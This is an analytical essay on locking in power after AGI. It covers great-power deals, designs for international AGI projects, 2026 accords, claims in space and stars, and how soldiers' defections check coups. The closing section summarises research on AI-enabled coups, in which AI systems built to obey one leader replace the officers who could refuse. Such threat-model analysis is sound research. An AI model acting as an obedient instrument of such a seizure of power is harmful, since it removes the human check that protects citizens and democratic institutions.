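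Forethought describes several ways to hold the parties to a deal. Both sides could grow at the same pace and answer small breaches with small retaliation, but only if each could see what the other was building and no single breach was enough to win. The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to check compliance with nuclear limits, and in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty they restricted their own defences so that both stayed vulnerable. Each side could also program AI systems to retaliate even when doing so no longer served a purpose. Or the two could build a joint military force, run by AI, to enforce the terms against both. That force would make the deal very hard to undo, since a government that regretted the terms would face an army stronger than its own.

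Forethought is unsure whether such a deal could hold but is "more hopeful than not". A deal that might fail can still be worth signing. If a breach only returned both sides to the original gamble, each would prefer the deal however unlikely it was to hold. But trusting the deal might lead a country to slow its own programme. If that cut its chance of winning after a breach from 50 to 30 per cent, then, with the same values as before, it should sign only if the deal had at least a 32 per cent chance of holding.

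The two powers would have less to regret under a shorter deal, in which they divided only the resources useful in the next 20 years and negotiated again near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, and Forethought thinks this may have made the treaty possible to sign. But a country that had pulled ahead before the new negotiation could dictate the terms, so both would have reason to race as the date approached.

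The signatories might also choose badly. Forethought cites the vouchers for shares of national wealth that the Russian government gave its citizens in the 1990s. Most people sold them almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Forethought suggests safeguards for deals between individuals, but nobody could impose them on two great powers. They include tests of understanding, a cap of perhaps 10 per cent on how much of their future resources people can stake, and a way to cancel deals that were clearly mistaken when people made them.

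Forethought's basic argument is that a voluntary deal improves both parties' prospects and hurts nobody else. The argument holds only if one of the two would otherwise take everything. If neither the US nor China would have won, a deal between them would divide up resources that countries such as India or Brazil would have kept. Future people, animals and any digital minds would also have no say in the deal.

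Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) accepts that most of those affected would go unrepresented, but argues that including more governments would not change this much. By its calculation, moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. This is a reasonable way to measure the diversity of values in charge, but a poor measure of fairness to the billions left out.

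### Four designs for a founding agreement

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) collects notes on a convention, an international project and a possible world government. The institute calls the notes work in progress and mostly does not plan to continue them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the research institute MIRI, proposes a treaty to halt development and gain time until people can develop superintelligence safely.

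| Design | Trigger | Founders | Voting rule | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on the intelligence explosion | A panel of experts judges that the explosion has begun | The United States, with delegates from countries that also pause | None set; the United States would probably decide | Each treaty would need its own |
| International AGI project | Negotiations among a few democracies | The United States and eight others | Votes follow equity, with 52 per cent for the United States | New rules five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first |
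| World government through AGI | An intelligence explosion that gives the first AGI project overwhelming power | Whoever runs that project | Fixed, weighted votes | Renegotiation after a set number of years |
| Treaty to halt development | Enough political will, perhaps built up in stages | The United States and China, then others | An Executive Council that starts with the two | Once AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous |

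To hold the convention, the United States would commit in advance to pause frontier AI development for a month once the experts declared that the threshold had been crossed. During that month, delegates would draft treaties on new weapons, newly valuable resources, the protection of democracy and the rights of digital beings. The threshold should come early enough that other countries' threats still matter, and late enough that leaders can see what is coming.

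A month is very short for this agenda, so the delegates would probably adopt whatever drafts already existed, as the UN's founders did. The main opportunity to influence the treaties would therefore come before the trigger, when few governments were paying attention. Forethought says it is unclear whether enforcement would work, and the United States might soon be strong enough to ignore what it had signed.

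**The international project.** Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's earlier *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argued that Intelsat is a better model than the Manhattan Project because AGI would probably be used mainly for commerce. The founders would be the five English-speaking countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany for their place in the chip supply chain. Taiwan would be left out to make China more likely to join. Choosing founders this way resembles the bargaining that gave France its permanent seat on the UN Security Council, and the choice could last as long.

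The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the eight other founders would share 15 per cent. Countries that abide by the rules would share 10 per cent, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need a two-thirds majority. These include amending the treaty and setting limits on what the AI's makers may train it to value.

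The two-thirds rule might not stop the United States from amending the treaty alone. Before anybody bought the last 23 per cent of the equity, the United States would have 52 of the 77 points already allotted, or 67.5 per cent, which would be enough if the rule counted only those points. It would also have enough if companies bought all the remaining equity, because companies get no votes. Forethought's summary of the plan prevents this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, but Forethought's draft treaty leaves that requirement out.

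All of the project's founders would have access to switches that could shut down its data centres, half of which would be outside the United States. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and no one could decrypt the weights unless six founders agreed.

The draft's rules are explicitly temporary. Intelsat's members also began with interim arrangements, agreed in 1964, and replaced them in 1973 with permanent ones that reduced American control. But Intelsat's satellites gave the United States no power to overrule the other members, whereas members of an AGI project might renegotiate after the project had built superintelligence. Forethought's own objection to short deals would then apply, because the new terms would reflect who was strongest by that time. Renegotiation could also stall, as the UN Charter's promised review conference has since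 1955, and the draft has no withdrawal clause and no rule for what happens if members fail to agree on new terms.

**World government through AGI.** Forethought thinks the first AGI project might become a world government without anyone founding one. Whoever ran the project would decide what its AI systems obeyed, and after a large intelligence explosion those systems could become more powerful than everyone else's. The project's internal rules would then become the world's constitution. Company bylaws would be a poor basis for a constitution, so Forethought would prefer that several democratic governments run the project, rather than one company or country.

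It also proposes fixed voting shares. If votes followed population, a country could take control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens or using robots to raise many children. But fixed shares would become less fair as populations changed. If one member's population grew tenfold while the others' stayed the same, each of its citizens would have a tenth of their original voting power. The founders would have to choose between a rule that members can exploit and one that becomes less representative over time, and either would be very hard to change later.

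Scher and colleagues propose a halt that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10²². No one could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023) had earlier combined a global cap on computing power with a multinational AGI consortium.

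Limits on the computing used to train AI would have to change often unless research into better algorithms also stopped. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After ten years at that rate, a training run at the permitted limit would match one that needs about 59,000 times as much computing today. They therefore propose restricting this research and having inspectors interview the few thousand or tens of thousands of people able to do it.

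Lifting the halt might require a record of solving alignment problems over several years, agreement among experts that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. These conditions depend on judgement, and some experts may never be satisfied. The first Executive Council would have only two members, so either could probably block any agreement to relax the rules. Either could also withdraw, and development could then resume fairly quickly because the chips would still exist.

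In Arrow and Fisher's terms, a halt keeps the option to build superintelligence later but gives up whatever good it would have done in the meantime. Building it without a halt may be irreversible. The weak point of a halt is its monitoring system, which could outlast its purpose and serve an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues admit this risk but think it is smaller than the risk from superintelligence controlled by perhaps one to ten people. An earlier MIRI research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), rates the danger of a bad lock-in as medium under a halt and high under an American national project. These ratings are MIRI's own judgements, and MIRI favours a halt.

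### What existed by December 2026

No government had signed anything like these designs by December 2026. The most prominent American document was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Trump called it "almost like a constitution", but it is one page long and no court can enforce it. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign.

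The signatories of the US AI accord promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no common auditor or single testing method. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies took on no new regulatory requirements, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message as "police yourselves". A company could abandon these promises immediately, with little consequence beyond embarrassment.

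The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The next exchange was due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

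Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both this statement and the Chinese account, in which Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Without a text, either government can later reinterpret or dismiss it.

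The European Union's AI Act is binding law and much harder to drop. Only the European Commission can formally propose an amendment, and both the European Parliament and a qualified majority of member governments must approve it. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The Commission can adjust some technical provisions itself unless Parliament or the governments object. One of these is the threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

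American states have passed their own AI laws. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. An ordinary majority in a state legislature can rewrite such laws, and Congress could override all of them with one statute. In 2025, Colorado's legislators postponed the state's AI law before it took effect.

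### Which provisions could harden?

Dates and numerical limits are the easiest to change. European legislators moved their deadlines before the main duties applied, and the Commission can revise its computing threshold as models improve. The oral understanding on military AI is weaker still, because either country can ignore it without changing anything. The incident channel may last longer because it costs little and both sides would want it in an emergency. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, for example, outlasted the Soviet Union.

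Definitions could last even if no one defends them. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered officials to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. Once contracts, budgets and later statutes rely on a definition, changing it means changing all of them. State laws can spread in a similar way. New York's legislators followed much of California's approach, and companies would rather file one set of reports than fifty.

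The most durable part of the AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders may be its arrangement for writing standards. The companies will meet regularly to agree on best practices, and the text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If Congress later wants a law quickly, the companies will have the most detailed draft, much as the State Department did in 1944. A new auditing industry would also depend on the companies that hire it, and would have reason to oppose a public inspectorate.

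In the larger designs, voting shares, founders' privileges and amendment rules are the provisions most likely to become hard to revise, because the people who benefit from them would have to agree to any change. A two-member council can revise a computing limit quickly, but the other members of an AGI project could not take away the American majority without American consent. People could still break or renegotiate these rules. They may not be able to change the values that a project trains into a superintelligent system, because once the system runs the project's security, the project's members might need its cooperation to retrain it. It is safest for the members to settle how they could retrain it, and who would have to agree, before they train it.

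## Would the first claims in space settle who holds the rest?

The founders of an agreement rarely give up their shares in it, and nearly everything still undivided lies beyond Earth. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that a division of the stars could become permanent without anyone building an institution to protect it.

He starts from an industrial explosion, after which people could cheaply send machines to other stars. He then assumes that star systems are defence-dominant, meaning much easier to hold than to take. Whoever settled a system first could keep it indefinitely, sell it or leave it to heirs. Owners might trade later, but their final holdings would still depend heavily on their initial ones.

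The need for resources beyond Earth could also come quickly. People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts of power, and about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the planet. If energy use doubled every year, the pace Binder estimates for an automated economy's output, it would match that sunlight in 13 years and the Sun's entire output 31 years after that. Waste heat would become a problem before energy use matched the sunlight reaching Earth.

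### Six hours of sunlight

The best-known estimate of the energy involved comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013). They were studying why we see no sign of aliens, so they asked how hard it would be for humanity to send a self-copying machine to every galaxy within reach. Their machine weighs 30 grams, including its AI. They based that figure on nature, where a one-gram acorn can build a tree. On arrival, the machine would land on an asteroid and copy itself.

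A fixed launcher in the solar system would throw each probe on its way, so the probe would need fuel only for braking. In the version that uses nuclear fusion, a 15-tonne probe leaves at 80 per cent of the speed of light, and two probes go to each of 762 million galaxies. This takes 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules. The launcher draws its power from a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, which turns a third of the Sun's output into useful energy. Half of that is lost in the launch, so the time needed is

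1.37 × 10³⁰ J / (3.8 × 10²⁶ W × ⅓ × ½) ≈ 21,600 seconds

or six hours. The material for the collectors would come from Mercury. Mining would begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface, and each batch of collectors would power the mining of the next. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the machines would use up Mercury in about 31 years.

The six-hour launch time depends heavily on the replicator's mass. The same launch would take 11,400 years with a 500-tonne replicator, the mass in a cautious design from 1980. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust the most vulnerable. Halving the fusion rocket's efficiency would, by their rocket equation, raise the probe's mass from about 15 tonnes to about 3,000 and the launch time from six hours to about seven weeks.

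Seven weeks is still very short, so the exact figure matters less than two assumptions behind the estimate. The first is that a machine can copy itself from raw rock, which nobody has built one to do, at 30 grams or at 500 tonnes. The second is that whoever launches the probes already has the energy collectors. Without them, the energy needed is large, since launching a single fusion probe would take about as much as the whole world now uses in three years.

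### What each way of dividing the stars would fix

MacAskill mentions three ways to allocate star systems: first come, first served; an auction; and some principled procedure, such as a negotiated division. Suppose one bloc has 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity, 60 per cent of global wealth and 15 per cent of the global population when settlement begins.

| Rule | The bloc's likely share | What would persist | Main difficulty |
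|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | About 99% | The balance of launch power in one short period | It rewards haste and waste |
| Auction, with everyone bidding the same fraction of their wealth | About 60% | The distribution of wealth on the day of the sale | Somebody needs the authority to sell |
| Negotiated division by population | 15% | The negotiators' idea of fairness, including whom they count | Those with the rockets have to agree |

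A first-come rule may also destroy part of what people are competing for. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* warns that settlers racing to get ahead of rivals could waste the energy of whole stars on accelerating more probes closer to the speed of light. The race would favour groups that want only to acquire and consume. How much energy settlers could waste is unclear, because nobody knows how quickly they could harvest a star.

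An auction would avoid the race and could divide its proceeds equally among everybody, so that people who can't reach space would still get something. But they would be paid only once, while the buyers would own the stars permanently. A negotiated division could be the fairest option or the worst, depending on the negotiators. If they chose a formula based on population, for example, they would have to decide whether digital people count, and they might get it wrong.

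### Who gets the best places in orbit and on the Moon?

Competition for space near Earth has already begun. Low orbits can safely hold only so many satellites, satellites that use the same radio frequencies interfere with one another, and few organisations can launch heavy loads cheaply. *AI+ Space*, by the American think tank SCSP, puts the number of satellites at about 1,500 in 2019 and more than 13,000 in 2025. Over roughly the same period, the number of tracked objects in orbit rose from 25,000 to 48,500.

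The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, Russia and China have all joined, bans national appropriation of space and celestial bodies by sovereignty claims, "use or occupation, or by any other means". Other stars are presumably celestial bodies too, so under the treaty no state may own one. But any party can leave the treaty with a year's notice. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* describes disputes over whether the ban binds private companies as well as states, and whether it covers resources that have already been extracted.

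A 2015 US law settled the second question for US citizens. They may own and sell what they extract from asteroids and other bodies, while the United States disclaims sovereignty over the bodies themselves. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the sea. *Exploring New Frontiers in Space Policy and Property Rights*, in the 2021 Economic Report of the President, argued that property rights would be critical for long-term investment in space. The comparison with fishing is weakest for deposits that do not renew themselves, because a company that removes all the ice from a crater has no need to own the crater.

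The Moon has few prime sites. Some ridges near the south pole are sunlit for most of the year and lie close to craters that may hold ice. The United States launched the Artemis Accords in 2020, and about 60 countries had signed them by early 2026. Under the accords, a country may announce a safety zone around its operations and ask others to coordinate before they enter. The accords describe these zones as temporary and no larger than the work requires. The accords are not legally binding, and neither China nor Russia has signed them. Some of the ridges are only a few hundred metres wide, so even a modest zone could cover a whole site.

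Officials already treat this as a race. In August 2025 NASA's acting head, Sean Duffy, ordered faster work on a nuclear reactor for the Moon and warned that the first country to build one could declare a "keep-out zone". Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Space* (2025) raises the same concern about whichever nation arrives first, even with the Outer Space Treaty in force. The Belfer Center also expects early arrivals to gain influence over later access.

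For radio frequencies, governments file their operators' plans with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. The operator with the earlier filing generally has priority, and later operators must avoid interfering with it. To discourage speculative claims, the rules give an operator seven years to start using the frequencies. The operator of a large constellation must launch 10 per cent of its satellites within two years after that deadline, half within five years and all within seven.

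Two recent proposals severely test these deadlines. In December 2025 China filed plans for about 193,000 satellites, and it would have to launch nearly 14,000 a year to finish by the end of 2039. A month later SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites as data centres. Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space* says the main attraction of putting them there is cheap energy from nearly constant sunlight. SpaceX's plan depends on its Starship rocket cutting launch costs to around $100 per kilogram or less.

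Early claims in orbit are still much easier to undo than the claims to stars that MacAskill discusses. Satellites in low orbit typically last about five years, so the owner of a million would have to replace about 200,000 a year. If it stopped, others could take its place. On Capoccia and Kelemen's reasoning, this makes any one filing less critical, because the same choice recurs. But an operator that can afford the replacements could hold its position for a very long time, and would get better at launching in the process.

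### Could one country pull up the ladder?

In November 2026 Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, and Tom Davidson discussed whether the United States could shut its rivals out of space. According to the summary in Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of global launch capacity once Starship is flying. Launches on SpaceX's partly reusable Falcon 9 already cost $857 per kilogram, compared with $8,571 on China's expendable Long March 2D, according to SCSP's *Space Race in the 21st Century*.

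The United States could use Golden Dome, its missile-defence programme, to turn its lead into a blockade. The programme's planned orbital interceptors are meant to destroy missiles soon after launch, and a rocket carrying satellites is a similar target. A rival could respond by jamming or hacking the interceptors, firing lasers at them from the ground or attacking launch sites. Satellites follow predictable paths and big rockets need large, fixed launch pads, so these attacks look easier than maintaining a blockade for decades. Debris from the fighting would also do the most harm to the country with the most satellites.

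Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it. That expectation is reasonable because shooting down a Chinese rocket would be an attack on a nuclear-armed state. But he and Davidson also asked whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. If interceptors could stop most of a rival's missiles, the rival's threats of retaliation would be a much weaker deterrent.

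The American lead may also be temporary. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China's Space Industry?* (2026) says the Chinese Communist Party believes its commercial space industry will surpass American capabilities by 2030. *Blind Spot Indicators for Space* (Abramson, Blanc and colleagues, 2026) finds that the American military advantage in space has been eroding.

A temporary lead would matter more if it helped the leader get further ahead. Parrack and Davidson discussed several possible advantages of going first, including access to scarce orbital slots, more chances to learn from failures, better space robots and material from beyond Earth. The advantage in material could grow fastest. Escaping the Moon's gravity takes about a twentieth of the energy per kilogram needed to escape Earth's, so a country with factories on the Moon could expand in space without paying to launch every tonne from Earth.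 A rival without such factories would fall further behind with each generation of machines.

But the contest might be over before that. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* guessed that growth on Earth alone could give one actor a decisive advantage, so space would add little. Another commenter suggested that a superintelligence on Earth could defeat a less capable AI that controlled a swarm around the Sun, despite the swarm's far greater energy. Both are guesses, but if they are right, an early lead in space industry could be neither necessary nor sufficient for winning.

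### Are stars easier to hold than to take?

*Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, argues that war in space would mostly favour the defender, though Millidge cautions that he is not a physicist. In a summary of the case by the podcast host Rob Wiblin, two civilisations, each with every technology that physics allows, occupy neighbouring galaxies 2.5 million light years apart. The attacker has three possible weapons.

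Lasers powered by a whole galaxy could destroy a planet in about a thousandth of a second, without warning. But an attacker 2.5 million light-years away sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It can hit stars and planets, whose paths are predictable, but it will miss small habitats that keep changing course.

Missiles travelling at 90 per cent of the speed of light can correct their aim on the way, but the defender could see them coming up to 280,000 years ahead and would only need to push them slightly off course. An invasion fleet has to brake, which reveals its position and takes enormous amounts of fuel. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a fusion rocket stopping from 80 per cent of the speed of light needs about 450,000 kilograms at launch for every kilogram it lands.

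Wiblin concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it, and that a land grab lasting a few million years will decide who owns what. But MacAskill's argument is about star systems. The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, so a defender there would have less than six months' warning of the same missile. A habitat could still dodge. If it changed its speed by one metre per second, it would be about 130,000 kilometres from its expected position by the time a laser beam arrived, roughly ten times the width of the Earth. Planets and other fixed targets would be exposed because they couldn't dodge.

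The case also assumes a mature defender, with scattered habitats, sensors everywhere and a hidden force for retaliation. A colony of one small machine on an asteroid has none of these. Settlers might therefore be easiest to dislodge in their first years or decades, when rivals have most reason to try. The contest would start within the solar system, where distances are light minutes or hours. *Colder Wars*, an essay on war in space, argues that mutual deterrence would fail there and that pre-emptive strikes are almost certain.

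Defence-dominance also protects owners only against rivals who want their resources. Some physicists speculate that a deliberate experiment could trigger vacuum decay, creating a bubble that expands at the speed of light and destroys everything inside it. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that this is possible with the most advanced technology. If it is, the reckless owner of a single star system could destroy all the others within reach.

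Physics makes it plausible that a mature galaxy could hold out against its neighbours. The case is much less complete for neighbouring stars, and the attacker probably has the advantage in orbit around Earth.

### Who would control a distant claim?

Even if settlers can hold a star, whoever sent them may not be able to control what they do. Kevin Kohler, cited by Forethought, observes that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months, roughly the sailing time from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. A message to the nearest star would take more than four years. A colony could ignore its founders for years before they found out, and punishing it would take even longer.

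There may be less drift than this suggests, because Armstrong and Sandberg's probes fly straight to their targets instead of hopping from star to star. At most two steps of settlement might separate the original culture from its remotest colony. The machines could also carry exact copies of their founders' goals, though the doubts about drift and shared flaws in any AI-run institution apply here too. But the first claims could have permanent effects even if the colonies didn't stay loyal. If American probes settled a star and their successors forgot about America, the first claim would still have determined who lived there.

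Claims without occupation have often failed. In 1494 Spain and Portugal divided the lands outside Europe between themselves in the Treaty of Tordesillas, and England, France and the Netherlands later ignored it. In 1976 eight countries on the equator claimed the stretches of geostationary orbit above their territory. They had no way to keep other countries' satellites out, and the countries that operated satellites did not accept the claim. A government that bought a star at an auction on Earth would be in a similar position if somebody else's probe were already there.

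Forethought proposes that every probe carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" that would stay more powerful than anyone else in the colony. It would stop settlers from seizing other people's stars, endangering the universe or causing suffering on a vast scale. No further probe could leave without a copy of it. The settlers could otherwise govern themselves as they wished, and they could ask the nightwatchman to enforce contracts with other systems. Parrack and others had suggested similar schemes before. The idea also appears in passing in a supplement to AI 2040, the AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 (described in Axios' *First look*, 2026).

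This would make a property claim binding without a fleet to defend it, but it would also be one of the most far-reaching lock-ins proposed. A fault shared by every copy could endanger all the colonies at once. Using different designs would reduce that risk but make it more likely that at least one nightwatchman was defective. The proposal allows later votes to change the rules, but making them easier to change would make them easier to subvert. Its proponents say they would probably oppose it without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow code.

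### When would the decisive moment fall?

The first probes would probably matter less than they seem to, because later, faster ones could overtake them. A probe travelling at 80 per cent of the speed of light takes 1,250 years to reach a star 1,000 light years away. One travelling at 99 per cent takes 1,010 years, so it could leave more than two centuries later and still arrive first. An early, slow launch would secure at most a few nearby stars, and only if the settlers could defend them by the time rivals arrived.

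The industrial base is more likely to settle who holds the rest. Whoever controlled a large share of the Sun's energy could, within weeks, launch fast probes to almost everywhere and stop anyone else's from leaving. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes several ways one actor could gain that control first, such as already having mines and factories in space, or investing on a scale that its rivals, preoccupied with surviving on Earth, could not afford. Unless governments agreed otherwise, the outcome would therefore be fixed while that industry was growing, years or decades before anything reached another star.

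Rules made on Earth could change the outcome only if the main powers adopted them before one of them had such a base. For now all rockets leave from Earth, which makes a rule about departures enforceable. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that people will eventually be too dispersed to coordinate and may want to settle beforehand what should be true for all their descendants. When it was written, 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* estimated that fewer than five people were researching the subject with the very long term in mind.

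Humanity would lose very little by waiting. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach, but by Armstrong and Sandberg's figures it removes no more than about one a year, out of some four billion that the fastest probes could reach. A state that expected its rival to launch first would think it had more to lose, so an agreement to wait would need inspection. That should be easier than inspecting AI research, since satellites can already detect every large rocket launch. It would become much harder once somebody had factories in the asteroid belt and a probe with a 30-gram payload.

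## Why does it matter whether soldiers, police and officials are human?

Treaties, borders and property claims last only while somebody enforces them. Enforcement has always taken large numbers of people, and any of them can fail to do their part. A soldier can refuse to fire, a police chief can wait for confirmation until it is too late to act, a clerk can leak a document to a newspaper, and a regiment can change sides. In an interview with the Belfer Center, the political scientist Erica Chenoweth credited Gene Sharp, a theorist of nonviolent action, with the idea that every ruler depends on the cooperation of people in several "pillars of support", such as the army and the civil service.

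A ruler can usually replace one person who refuses, so an order fails only when too many refuse at once. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that institutions can currently delegate tasks only to humans, whose goals often differ from those of the person in charge. These differences inconvenience most employers, but they also limit what a tyrant can get people to do.

Soldiers' ability to disobey limits elected governments too, because officers who can refuse to shoot demonstrators can also depose a president. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* counts 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. Replacing soldiers with machines would therefore remove the danger of a military coup along with the safeguard of soldiers who can refuse orders.

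### How much do defections matter?

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth 2008) covers 323 resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to end a regime, expel an occupier or secede. Major nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for violent ones. The study counts as defections only large-scale breakdowns in the security forces' execution of orders, not ordinary desertions.

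Among the 94 nonviolent campaigns they could analyse in detail, they reported that security-force defections made success 46 times more likely. The figure is a ratio of odds, and odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a campaign without defections has a 20 per cent chance of success, multiplying its odds by 46 raises that chance to about 92 per cent, which is 4.6 times as high. Ninety-four campaigns are also few for a model with nine variables, so the exact size of the effect deserves little weight.

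The direction of cause is harder to establish. Each campaign appears in the data only once, at its peak, so the figures do not show whether soldiers defected before the campaign was winning or because it was already winning. Stephan and Chenoweth say their design cannot settle this. They also found that defections had no significant effect on the success of violent campaigns, and that nonviolent methods did not significantly raise the chance of defection. Defections occurred in about 52 per cent of successful nonviolent campaigns, so nearly half won without them. Officials or business leaders may have withdrawn their support instead, as Stephan and Chenoweth suggest happened in much of eastern Europe in 1989.

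Singh's work helps explain why soldiers defect together or not at all. He spent 300 hours interviewing coup participants. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* describes his detailed study of seven attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". Most of the officers told him that their politics had little influence on which side they took. They wanted to be on the winning side, for their own sake and for their soldiers'. Plotters therefore seize radio stations to announce that they have already won, and coups led by senior generals succeed more often because others expect them to succeed.

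In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), the historian Danny Orbach accepts much of this but thinks Singh underrates loyalty and belief. In July 1944 the German officers plotting against Hitler assumed their troops would not follow them while he was alive. In Tokyo in February 1936 a coup was gaining support until the emperor, whom even the rebels considered divine, ordered the army to put it down. Turkish rebels seized a major television station in 2016 and announced their victory, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds a case from Ghana, where a 1967 coup attempt collapsed because loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters.

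These objections complicate the coordination account but don't refute it, because officers' expectations of one another depend partly on what they all believe. But success rates are a poor guide to how strong the human check is. In *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026), plotters move only when their prospects justify the risk of hanging, so a success rate near one-half reflects how much risk they accept, not how strong the regimes are. Similarly, a ruler who expects soldiers to disobey may never give the order, and no dataset of campaigns or coups records the orders that rulers decided against giving.

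### Leipzig, Moscow and Beijing

On 9 October 1989, a month before the Berlin Wall opened, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. The authorities had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen, and hospitals had prepared for casualties. Some militiamen did not report for duty. Six well-known residents, including the conductor Kurt Masur and three local party secretaries, appealed over loudspeakers for calm. Helmut Hackenberg, the district's acting party chief, telephoned Egon Krenz in Berlin for instructions, and Krenz said he would call back. The crowd was already moving and Krenz had not called when the local leaders told their forces to act only in self-defence. By the time Krenz called to approve, most of the march was over.

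Few people in Leipzig mutinied. The crackdown failed mainly because officials hesitated, and nobody wanted to be responsible for a shooting. Stephan and Chenoweth's strict measure of defection could easily miss a case like this.

The plotters of the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow included the Soviet vice-president, the head of the KGB and the ministers of defence and the interior. They held Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home and sent tanks into the capital, where Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in the parliament building. According to Orbach's summary of Singh's account, the plotters had far more force than Yeltsin, but his side spread the story that they were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting in great numbers. The plotters were almost certain that their troops would disobey, so they cancelled the planned assault on the building at the last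 moment. Members of the KGB's Alpha unit, which was supposed to lead it, said afterwards that they had refused to take part.

Singh considers Moscow the hardest test of his theory because the coup collapsed even though the high command supported it. Accounts differ over how much open refusal there was and how much the plotters only feared it, but either was enough to stop them.

Soldiers' refusal to obey does not always stop a crackdown. The Chinese government declared martial law in Beijing on 20 May 1989, and crowds of residents blocked the first columns of troops. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his soldiers into the city, and a military court later sent him to prison for five years. The leadership replaced him, pulled the troops back and brought in units from other regions. On the night of 3 June, the troops shot their way to Tiananmen Square,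 and Xu's former army led the advance from the west. Estimates of the number killed range from several hundred to several thousand.

The leaders used about 200,000 troops from an army of roughly three million. If they needed no more than that, over nine in ten soldiers could have refused without stopping them, as long as the leaders could find the ones who would obey. Xu's refusal did little to hinder them because they had other generals and two weeks to find willing ones.

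### Coups without accomplices

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI would let one person or a very small group take power, even in an established democracy. They describe three ways it would do so.

The simplest risk is that AI systems are openly built to obey whoever is in charge. A president who wants to close the legislature now has to find officers willing to do it. If the government replaced those officers with AI systems built to obey the president, willing officers would no longer be needed. Nobody would have to hack the systems, because the order would go through the normal chain of command.

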